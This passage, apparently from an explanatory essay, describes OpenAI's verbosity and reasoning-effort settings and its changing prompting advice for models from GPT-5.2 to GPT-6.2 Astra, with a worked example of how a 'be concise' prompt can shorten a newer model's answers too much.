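OpenAI also lets developers choose how long its models' answers should be. *Using GPT-5.2* describes a verbosity setting that can be low, medium (the default) or high. The setting gives the model a general range of lengths, and instructions from developers or users can still adjust an answer within that range. When the model writes code, medium and high produce longer programs with explanations in them, while low produces shorter programs with few comments. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that developers who want concise responses start with low.

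A separate setting, reasoning effort, controls how much work the model does before it answers. A developer can therefore ask for a lot of reasoning and a short answer, which avoids the problem in Hakim's test, where limiting the answer also limited the reasoning. The verbosity setting lets the developer choose the length. The developer usually knows more about the audience than OpenAI does, but may not know what a particular user wants.

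OpenAI's advice on prompts has changed with its models. The *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, from December 2025, describes GPT-5.2 as more concise than its predecessors but still recommends giving it explicit length limits. A later guide, *Using GPT-6*, warns that GPT-6 Astra tends towards detailed, formatted answers, and offers developers a prompt that asks for concise paragraphs with "enough support to be useful". However, GPT-6 Astra gave the shortest answers on average of the nine models that OpenAI compared on HealthBench, so how wordy a model seems depends on the task and the settings.

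GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is more concise by default. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guide suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise". In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output, so the total can fall while the visible answer stays the same length.

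An instruction that worked well with one model can make a new model's answers worse. For example, if "be concise" shortens answers by 40%, a model that normally writes 300 words would write 180. For a question that needs at least 150 words, this removes padding and leaves enough. But a new model that normally writes 200 words would write only 120, leaving out something useful. The developer hasn't changed the prompt and may not notice the problem, particularly if they measure only length.
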